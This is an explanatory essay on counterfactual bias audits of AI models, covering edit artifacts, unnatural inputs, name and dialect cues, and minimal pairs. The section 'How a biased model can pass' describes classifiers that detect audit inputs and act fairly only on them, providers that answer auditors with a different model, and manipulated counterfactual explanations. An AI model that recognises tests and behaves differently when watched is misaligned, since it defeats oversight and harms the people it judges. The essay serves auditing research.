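Suppose that changing an applicant's race to Black lowers a model's approval rate by 10 percentage points. The program that rewrites the application also corrects the spelling, which raises approval by 6 points, and polishes the style, which adds another 4. The measured difference is −10 + 6 + 4 = 0, so the auditor clears a biased model. With the same side effects, an auditor testing a model that ignores race would report a 10-point bias that doesn't exist. If the program fails to change the applicant's race in some pairs of original and rewritten applications, the −10 term moves closer to zero.

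The sum is valid only if each part has the same size whatever the others are. Consider a model with these invented approval rates:

| | Ordinary file | File with an edit artifact |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant | 70% | 50% |
| Black applicant | 60% | 50% |

In ordinary files, the approval rate is 70% for white applicants and 60% for Black applicants, so race lowers it by 10 points. The artifact lowers the rate for white applicants by 20 points, to 50%, and race makes no difference once the artifact is present. An auditor who edits an ordinary white applicant's file to make the applicant Black, and introduces the artifact in the process, therefore measures a drop of 20 points, not the 30 that the two effects add up to. Counting race first attributes 10 points to race and 10 to the artifact. Counting the artifact first attributes all 20 to the artifact. The measured drop therefore has no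 single division into a part due to race and a part due to editing, although race has a definite effect in ordinary files.

### Why unfamiliar inputs get arbitrary answers

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many functions fit the same examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their shared value. The functions *x*₁, *x*₂ and 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ all fit perfectly. If an auditor then sets *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to 0, they return 1, 0 and 2. The training data don't determine which function the model learns, so its answer depends on its design and the random numbers that training started from.

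Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that means "word hidden". The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model couldn't have learned there whether it is positive or negative. Yet every importance score is the difference between the model's output for a word and its output for the placeholder.

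Even a small edit can produce an unnatural input. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) found that the usual search for a counterfactual explanation, which looks for a nearby input with a different outcome, could end where real data almost never occur, even for a simple linear model. The search measures how far the new input is from the original but not how common such inputs are. They propose treating the original and the counterfactual as a pair drawn from the same population. Activation steering can similarly create internal states inside a model that no ordinary input would produce.

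### Lessons from removing features

Researchers ran into this problem when testing explanations of image classifiers. A common test removed the pixels that an explanation ranked most important and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A steep fall was supposed to show that the explanation had correctly identified the important pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The first result was misleading because most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original classifier had never learned to use it in that form. Their proposed test, ROAR (remove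 and retrain), therefore retrains the classifier after each removal. In this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

Retraining doesn't solve the auditor's problem. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier is a different model from the one under study, and an auditor needs to know about the one in use. Hase and colleagues add that when a single trained model's confidence drops, the cause is clearly the replaced features. They argue that people misinterpret the result because they expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on off-distribution inputs it also reflects arbitrary factors such as the random starting point.

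One proposed remedy is to include inputs with missing words in the original training. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on such inputs and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. It also changed the explanations' scores, by 24 points in one comparison, which suggests that the earlier scores had partly measured reactions to strange inputs. Only a developer can apply this remedy, and they have to do it before the audit.

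Later work found that retraining can distort results too. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a retrained classifier can learn to guess the label from the shape of the removed area. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR leaves in place the pixels that an explanation scores as evidence against the predicted class, and that these can still help a retrained classifier find the right answer. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that explanations produce. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet ROAR scores improved in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur. Removing one random rectangle covering 90% of each bird photograph left retrained classifiers with 5% accuracy, while removing randomly scattered pixels left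 them with 62%, though neither choice used any knowledge of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. It does control for them, but its scores also depend on the shape of the removed area.

How unfamiliar an edited input is depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, altered film-review sentences and counted a result as off-distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. For a general-purpose version of Google's Gemma-2b, replacing words with placeholders made 93% to 100% of sentences off-distribution, compared with 20% to 81% for deleting words and 1% to 11% for having another language model fill the gaps with new words. For a version of Gemma trained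 on the reviews themselves, no method exceeded 2.3%. Even a predictable sentence can be an invalid edit, because it may differ from the original in ways the auditor didn't intend.

The errors from unnatural inputs don't necessarily cancel out over many inputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier labelled it "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the blacked-out areas shifted predictions towards "healthy" in particular, so testing more scans this way would make an auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

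They reduced the skew without retraining the classifier by fitting a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions for altered scans matched those for the originals. An auditor couldn't fit such a correction to pairs that differ in race, because it would remove any effect of race as if it were an error.

### How a biased model can pass

An auditor might have wrongly concluded that the tumour classifier relied on the blacked-out areas. Unnatural inputs can also hide a real dependence.

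Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers to do this on purpose. LIME and SHAP are widely used tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. They create many altered versions of a record, submit them to the model and fit a simple formula to its answers. The altered records often look odd. LIME adds random noise to every feature, for example, which can give a defendant 2.4 previous convictions. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones and combined it with two classifiers:

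- *e(x)* = *f(x)* if *x* looks like a real record
- *e(x)* = *ψ(x)* otherwise

Here *f* is a biased classifier, *ψ* is one that ignores the sensitive attribute, and *e* is the combination that an auditor would test. In one experiment, *f* labelled African American defendants in Broward County, Florida, as high-risk and all others as low-risk. The version of *e* built to fool LIME made the same decisions as *f* on every real record held back for testing, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for all of those records. For one defendant, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0. SHAP ranked the irrelevant feature first for 84% of the defendants.

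The same trick would work against a counterfactual audit. Suppose a model approves white applicants 30 percentage points more often than Black applicants, but treats everyone alike when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of the auditor's pairs, recognising both files in each, the auditor measures

0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 0 = 3 percentage points

At a detection rate of 50%, the result would be 15 points. The auditor can't scale the figure back up without knowing the detection rate. If the noise per pair stays the same, it also takes about a hundred times as many pairs to distinguish a 3-point gap from chance as it does a 30-point gap.

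An audit can wrongly clear a model even when its developer is honest. Language models can sometimes recognise a test without anyone having built a detector, and an unrealistic setting can hide a bias even when the model doesn't recognise the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked leading models of that year to screen job candidates and told them not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Comparing the candidates in each pair couldn't reveal that the generic prompt was unrepresentative, because both had received the same prompt.

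Altered records are harder for a model to detect when they closely resemble real ones, so *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes making them more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead uses a sample of realistic records to detect the attack, though such records can be expensive to collect. It also finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered records are more realistic.

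Realistic inputs don't help if the provider knows which queries come from the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that uses one model to answer auditors and another to answer users, and suggests checking the answers against the auditor's prior knowledge of which answers are plausible. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to hide which items in a larger, agreed set the auditor is testing, so the provider can't correct only those items. But the provider still knows the whole set, so it can adjust its answers for that set and treat people outside it differently.

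Slack and colleagues later showed that an audit can fail even when its inputs look realistic. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) examines audits that compare how much people in different groups would have to change to get a better decision. The researchers trained models for which the usual search found similarly large changes for both groups. Adjusting the starting record slightly, for example by half a year of age, led the search to a much smaller change, and a dishonest owner could make this adjustment for the favoured group alone. In the most extreme case, the adjustment made the required change 20 times smaller, although the groups looked almost equal without it. The suggested changes were about as realistic as those from an unmanipulated model, so a check for strange inputs wouldn't have caught the problem. Starting the search from slightly randomised records reduced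 the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, but the model trained against that search was less accurate.

### Checking an edit

A *sham edit* puts an input through the same editing process but leaves the attribute unchanged. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this control on four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. Changing the name on a top-five résumé to one that suggested another race or gender pushed the résumé out of the top five nearly half the time. Changing it to another name from the same group had a similar effect, and in one model, Mistral's mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top-five résumés. Without these comparisons, the first result would look like severe discrimination.

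Counting the top-five résumés that an edit pushes out exaggerates harm, because a résumé already in the top five can only keep its place or lose it. Comparing edits in opposite directions is more informative. In mistral-embed, changing a male name to a female one pushed out 63% of top-five résumés, while the opposite change pushed out 28%. General sensitivity to small edits doesn't explain that difference.

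A sham edit can't reveal an off-target change that occurs only when the attribute changes, such as a warmer tone in letters rewritten for women. It also fails when the artifact's effect depends on the attribute. In the table of approval rates, a sham edit of a white applicant's file lowers approval from 70% to 50%, the same drop the real edit causes. An auditor who subtracts one drop from the other concludes that race has no effect.

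Reversing the edit is another way to separate the attribute from the artifact. The auditor edits white applicants' files to make them Black and Black applicants' files to make them white. If the attribute effect is *t* and the artifact effect is *a*, and they add, the two differences are:

- white to Black: *t* + *a*
- Black to white: −*t* + *a*

Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result gives *t*, and halving their sum gives *a*. If approval changes by −12 points in the first direction and +4 in the second, then *t* = −8 and *a* = −4. A related correction for machine-written edits is to rewrite a text twice, so that both versions being compared carry traces of rewriting. Neither correction removes an off-target change that reverses along with the attribute. For example, if the Black names also suggest lower incomes than the white names, the income effect will remain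 in *t*.

Reversal also assumes that the parts add. In the same table, the differences are −20 and −10, which give *t* = −5. The true effect in ordinary files is −10, and the sham edit gave an estimate of 0. Disagreement between the two checks is a sign that the simple sum may not hold.

A second editing method is a useful check if it is likely to fail in different ways from the first. Karvonen and Marks conveyed race through names and also through membership in a college alumni group, comparing Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but acknowledge that a college can still suggest things other than race. If names and colleges produce similar gaps, the gaps are less likely to be an artifact of either edit. If the gaps differ, one edit may be faulty, or the model may be responding to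 particular cues rather than to race itself. A second method adds less if it is built in the same way as the first. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that three language models used as editors led to consistent rankings of explanation methods, but they had trained all three on the same task, so the editors might share faults.

People who aren't told which inputs were edited can rate how realistic each one looks and say which attribute they perceive. They may notice a leftover "Mr" or an odd combination of facts. But a model can react to traces that no person would see, and text that people find strange may resemble the model's training data. So the auditor can also train a detector to separate original inputs from edited ones, as Slack and colleagues did. The test set should contain edits in both directions, or the detector may succeed only because more of the edited files belong to one group.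 A detector that does no better than guessing is reassuring, but another model might still find a trace.

Naturally occurring pairs contain no edit artifacts. An auditor can look for real files that differ in the attribute but match on the other recorded features, then compare the gap in the model's decisions on these pairs with the gap on edited pairs. Unlike the other checks, this can expose a setting that is unnatural for both versions of every edited pair, provided the auditor submits the real files as the deployed system would. But real files can differ in unrecorded features, so a difference between the two gaps doesn't prove that the edits caused it. Some files also have no real match, particularly where the groups' features barely overlap.

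### Testing rare cases on purpose

Auditors sometimes deliberately choose unusual inputs. The model also decides the cases of people who rarely appear in the data, and bias could easily go unnoticed among them. A model's response to a strange input is still part of its behavior, so Hase and colleagues' observation about single trained models supports such tests, even though a demand for realism may seem to forbid them.

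A rare input can still be realistic. Transgender women can have prostate cancer, so a record of a woman with that disease can describe a real patient. Such records could distort the average in an audit of how a model treats men and women in general, but they are the ones to test when the audit is about transgender patients. Even then, a man's record with the pronouns changed is a poor substitute for a transgender woman's real record, which might mention her medical history and hormone treatment. The edited record has to resemble what the deployed system would receive about such a person.

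The auditor also has to avoid giving rare cases too much weight. Suppose a model shows a 40-point gap for a profile that describes 1% of applicants and no gap for anyone else. The average gap across all applicants is 0.4 points, but if half the test files have the rare profile, the audit's average is 20 points. Neither average shows the 40-point gap for the affected applicants, so the auditor should report it separately.

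Inputs that no real case could produce, such as an applicant with a negative age, can show how a system handles errors or deliberate abuse, but a gap between groups on such inputs is weak evidence about how the model treats real applicants. Results on rare or impossible inputs may also change when the model is retrained from a different random starting point, because the training data may barely constrain its answers to them. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the test on each new version.

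## What does swapping a name or an identity label change?

Auditors often convey race or gender to a model through a name, a method that comes from field experiments on employers. In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the estimated benefit of eight more years of experience.

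No employer saw the same résumé under both names, so the experiment could only measure an average difference. Employers called back more white than Black applicants for 8.4% of the advertisements and more Black than white applicants for 3.5%. For the remaining 88%, they called back equal numbers from both groups, and in most of those cases they called nobody.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to look for names much more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people didn't reliably associate with that race. They note that, strictly speaking, their results concern how Black or white a name sounds. They chose names over membership in a minority organisation because they thought membership was especially likely to convey more than race.

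### What else a name conveys

Names can convey more than race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, took first names from New York birth records and asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with them. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the babies given the name had Black mothers. But 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents identified names as Black 91.8% of the time for the quarter of Black names whose mothers had the least education, and 59.5% of the time for the quarter whose mothers had the most.

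Gaddis measured perceived race, not perceived class, but the result means that an auditor who keeps only the most recognisable Black names will tend to keep those that less-educated mothers choose. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* measures perceived class directly. In five surveys of 1,004 to 5,631 respondents each, Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class.

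The choice of names can therefore change an audit's result even if the decision-maker stays the same. Suppose an employer judges from each name whether an applicant is Black or white, reacts only to that judgement, and calls back applicants it perceives as Black 5 percentage points less often. At Gaddis's recognition rates, an audit would find a gap of 0.918 × 5 = 4.6 points using the names of the least-educated quarter and 0.595 × 5 = 3.0 points using those of the most-educated quarter. An employer who penalised applicants for seeming poor could produce the same pattern, so an auditor couldn't identify the cause from the two gaps alone.

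Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for such a class effect and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who chose it. This is evidence that class didn't drive the callback gap they found, but it doesn't show how the same names would affect a model's decisions.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured what people and models infer from names. In the benchmark, models make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and each profile is given six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. Several of the benchmark's 30 names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers and four models from three companies rated each name without seeing a profile.

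| Reading of the name | Human panel | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race | 100% | 100% for all four |
| Black names read as lower-status | 56% | 0% to 93%, depending on the model |
| White names read as lower-status | 0% | 0% for all four |
| Hispanic names read as foreign-born | 95% | 70% for Llama, 100% for Qwen |

The models agreed completely about the race of the names but not about their status. Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, never classified a Black name as lower-status, while another model did so 93% of the time. A name swap may therefore change both race and apparent class for one model but only race for the other. The two models may show different gaps in an audit even if they treat race the same way. Morla and colleagues do not attribute any result for Hispanic names to race, because those names also suggested foreign birth.

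The names had little effect on the benchmark's decisions. The researchers tested 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt, and found a consistent difference between groups in four, all in hiring. In those four, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The human panel had also found white men's names harder to pronounce than most, so pronunciation rather than race might explain the low scores. Removing the surname Schroeder, which was part of the hardest name, left the direction unchanged in three of the four cases and enlarged the effect in two, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

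Using six names instead of two also raises the instability floor. The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is larger on average than the gap between two scores, even if all of them vary only by chance. For normally distributed scores, it is 2.25 times as large. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six names with the difference between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity. Almost all of that ratio came from comparing six scores with two. They now compare the spread across six names with the spread that repeated runs would produce across six scores.

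A model may also associate a name with status without this affecting its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. For each surname, the models first distributed 100 points across levels of school or university prestige. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the highest levels 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it scored applications that were identical except for the name, the surname made practically no difference. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Models with stronger associations didn't show reliably larger effects, though a comparison of only eight models is imprecise. A perception test like the one in AgentFairBench can show which signals a name carries,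 but the auditor has to examine decisions to find out which of those signals affect them.

### Names, dialect, past conversations and labels

A name is only one possible cue for race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues for the same groups using 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone has broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2, and conveyed race in four ways:

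- a first name, in a note of the kind an assistant stores about its user
- dialect, for which a language model rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English and a native speaker reviewed the result
- dialogue history, meaning earlier conversations between a person from the group and a language model, placed before the request
- an explicit label in a stored note, such as "User is a Black male"

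For each request, they calculated how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then measured how strongly these shifts correlated between different cues for the same racial group. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues produced the same pattern of shifts across requests, and 0 that the patterns were unrelated.

| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
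|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Dialogue histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Dialogue histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Black and white versions of the same cue shifted the answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), while the correlation between different types of cue for the same group was only 0.66. Most of the shift therefore came from adding a name, a label or a conversation, regardless of the race it signalled. An auditor who compared a file with a Black name to a file with no name could easily mistake the effect of having a name for an effect of race.

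The correlations may partly reflect how Tonneau and colleagues calculated them. They subtracted the same no-cue answers each time, so random variation in those answers raises all the correlations. For each request, they averaged the shifts over many names but had only one dialect version, and the extra noise lowers the correlations for dialect. Noise is unlikely to explain all the lower correlations, because the dialogue histories also matched other cues less closely, even though the researchers averaged over 50 sets of them.

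The choice of cue also affected which group fared better. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues produced racial gaps with opposite signs and 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. A single cue gave the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

Eight out of nine is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single conflicting pair was enough to count, and the seven sources of cues for race make up to 21 pairs for each combination of model and task. Names and dialogue histories also tended to leave the two groups almost equal, so some of the conflicts may involve very small gaps. Dialect and explicit labels produced larger gaps. The dialect comparison is further complicated because it compares African American English with unmarked standard English, not with a typically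 white dialect.

### Recognising a cue and reacting to it

The cues differed greatly in how often they led a model to identify the user as Black. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify users as Black, white or unknown, it identified Black users from 99.3% of explicit labels but only 9.7% of the dialect prompts and fewer than 2% of the dialogue histories. For names, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 35.6% depending on the list. Differences in setup may explain why recognition was perfect in AgentFairBench. Morla and colleagues showed the models full names on their own, while Tonneau and colleagues used first names inside a longer request and allowed the answer "unknown".

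Leavitt's correction for imperfect cues divides a cue's effect on the decision by its effect on perceived race. If white names never led GPT-5.2 to identify a user as Black, the correction would multiply the measured effect of a Black name by about 3 for the most recognisable list of names and about 12 for the least recognisable. The corrected estimate would be valid only if names have no effect on the model's answers when it doesn't recognise the race they signal.

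Dialect clearly broke this condition in OLMo2. The model never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected those of the other two models. The ratios of outcomes for Black and white users were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks, where 1 means equality. The effect can't be divided by a recognition rate of zero, and the model presumably reacted to the wording itself. However, a model's stated guess may not reveal everything it has inferred.

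The cues also changed the text's reading level, which dialogue histories raised and dialect lowered. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5.2, for example, suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it took the user to be Black rather than white, and $254 lower for each additional school grade of reading difficulty. The race the researchers had meant to convey made no reliable difference once they accounted for reading level and the race the model inferred.

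### Ratings, rankings and list order

An audit's result may also depend on how the auditor asks for a decision. Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data, then sent five current models 40,726 requests using AgentFairBench profiles under 40 names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applications.

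The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons (four group contrasts in three domains and three formats) remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, about half the difference in the charitable-aid study. This result was significant only before the correction.

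A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference, so Vohra and Ravikiran also calculated how large a difference their data could exclude. After they added 12,000 ranked places to the hiring test, the data ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid study, 0.067 positions. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of that size. When the researchers planted a disparity of 0.50 positions in the triage rankings, their method recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect a planted disparity of 0.10.

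Ranking is a poor fit for paired inputs. The models ranked the four applications equal every time when they differed only in the applicant's name, but also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality and balance the names across quality levels and list positions. The effect of a name then appeared only as an average over many rankings, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, so their result doesn't rule out a reversal in audits that force the model to choose an order.

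Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. But an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake an order effect of this size for racial bias.

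The researchers' check on the wording of the instructions almost produced a false finding because, in the subset it used, Black names had been assigned to weaker applications. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with white names averaged 3.39. Rewording seemed to lower the scores of Black names by 0.32 points relative to white names, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

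### Why a bare prompt can hide a gap

Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, which contain much less than a real employer might supply. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points, but only after they added company details or a demand for selectivity. All of their prompts told the model not to discriminate, so their experiment also shows that such instructions can work in a simple prompt and fail in a more detailed one.

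The gap depended on the combination of details in the prompt. Text from Meta's careers page raised it from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same text produced gaps of 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the preference for Black and female candidates, but removing those statements made little difference.

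Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Selectivity may matter because it moves the threshold for acceptance. Suppose a Black name adds 2 points to a candidate's score out of 100. If 1% of candidates score less than 2 points below the threshold, the name raises the acceptance rate by 1 percentage point. If the employer moves the threshold to where 12% of candidates are that close, the same 2 points raise the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points. A prompt that leads a model to accept or reject almost everyone leaves little room for any gap. This explanation is incomplete unless company details also changed how many candidates were near the threshold.

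A name's effect can depend on the rest of the input, so finding no gap on a bare prompt shows only how the model behaves on that prompt. An auditor needs to use the deployed system's actual prompt, or test a range of plausible ones and report each result. More realistic prompts don't always widen the gap, as the effect of asking for reasoning shows. Karvonen and Marks's own prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions, and newer models have since replaced those they tested. They also found little bias with simple prompts, so Vohra and Ravikiran's null results with newer models don't show that the problem has gone away.

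### Pain treatment

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether names reveal a bias that explicit labels hide. Young and Matthews started from evidence that US clinicians give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. They reasoned that a model might respond carefully to a stated race but less carefully to a name. They gave four open models six cases of acute pain, each with eight combinations of race and sex, conveyed by either a label or one of two names per group. They compared each answer with the answer for a white man with the same case and random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. A larger study covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by clinicians.

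Using names didn't reveal a hidden disparity. After correction for multiple testing, there were no statistically significant differences in the first study or in any of the larger study's 1,386 comparisons. Every difference in the models' pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in treatment decisions.

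The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration, although differences in software and prompt format may account for some of that range. The audit used a single prompt with a fixed answer format. Given Karvonen and Marks's findings, the result may not hold inside a hospital's own system, where the prompt could contain much more.

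### One effect measured badly, or several effects?

When cues for the same group give different results, race may still have a single effect that some of the cues measure badly. Names give consistent results: the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used had very few names in common, yet shifted the models' answers in almost the same way. Differences in how often models recognise the cues could also explain why explicit labels often produced larger gaps than names. But poor recognition can only shrink the effect of perceived race, not reverse it, so the reversals must come from chance or from something else that the cues convey.

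Tonneau and colleagues prefer the other interpretation, that models react to particular signals and there may be no single effect of race behind them. A person who gets worse advice because of their dialect has a real complaint even if the model never infers their race. How much the dialect effect adds to the gap between groups depends on how many people in each group write that way. Suppose a dialect lowers the chance of a favourable answer by 6 percentage points, and 20% of Black users and no white users write in it. If names have no effect and the groups are otherwise alike, swapping names will show no gap, but the gap between the groups will be 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 points. Both figures are correct, because the name swap estimates an all-else-equal effect and the group gap estimates a within-group effect.

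The second interpretation fits the OLMo2 results better, but auditors shouldn't use it to excuse a badly made cue. A language model generated the dialect prompts, and it might have used more dialect features than real speakers do, or different ones. If OLMo2 reacted to those discrepancies, the audit measured an artifact of the edit. A cue's extra features count as part of a group's treatment only if they occur in the deployed system's inputs and differ between the groups there. An auditor can check both conditions against messages from real users.

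Mossé and colleagues proposed that an auditor may speak of a single effect of race if the average effect is close to almost all of the individual effects. Effects in opposite directions can pass this test if they are small. Outcome ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 are both very close to their average, whereas ratios of 0.92 and 1.08 might fail. The auditor should decide how close is close enough before seeing the results, and also needs a reason for choosing each cue. If a system screens standardised application forms that contain names but almost no free writing, a name swap covers the main way race could affect its decisions. A chat assistant receives its users' own wording in every message, so an audit that only swaps names would miss any effect of dialect.

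## Who should edit the text, people or language models?

A script can swap a name, but changing a text's dialect, tone or sentiment requires a person or language model to rewrite it, because these qualities depend on wording throughout the text. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model for this. Before language models could do it well, researchers paid people to make such edits, and the procedures those researchers used are still a useful standard for an audit.

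### How people write minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is a pair of texts that differ as little as possible apart from the property under study. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat".

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected thousands of pairs of original and edited texts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers, with instructions to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put the words "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, which made the praise sarcastic. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because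 the sentiment hadn't changed. They found no acceptable revision for 60 reviews.

Their second task, *natural language inference*, had a stricter check. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one sentence to change this relationship and left the other unchanged. Three different workers then judged each new pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts, settled the other cases themselves and discarded about 9% of the data.

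Kaushik and colleagues wanted to train classifiers on the pairs, which are known as *counterfactually augmented data*. In the original reviews, "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a simple classifier learned to rely on both words. The editors had no reason to change these words, so each now appeared in a positive and a negative version of the same review. Classifiers trained on both versions did not rely on them. The pairs are also suitable for an audit, because the film's genre stays fixed while the sentiment changes.

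Reversing a review's sentiment is supposed to change the correct answer, but most audits make edits that should leave it unchanged, such as rewriting a loan application in another dialect. These edits need a different check, in which a second annotator confirms that the dialect changed and that everything relevant to the loan stayed the same, preferably without knowing which version is the original.

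Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts, rather than crowd workers, edit the text. A *contrast set* is a small group of edited versions of one test example, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, most of which they had built themselves. They listed the abilities each dataset was meant to test, then edited examples to cover them. They kept models out of the process because an editor who sees a model's answers may start targeting that model's weaknesses.

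The models did worse on the edited texts. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the score on a reading test that requires arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To check whether the edited texts were just more confusing, researchers who hadn't written them took four of the tests. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, though their score on one reading test fell by 6.8 points.

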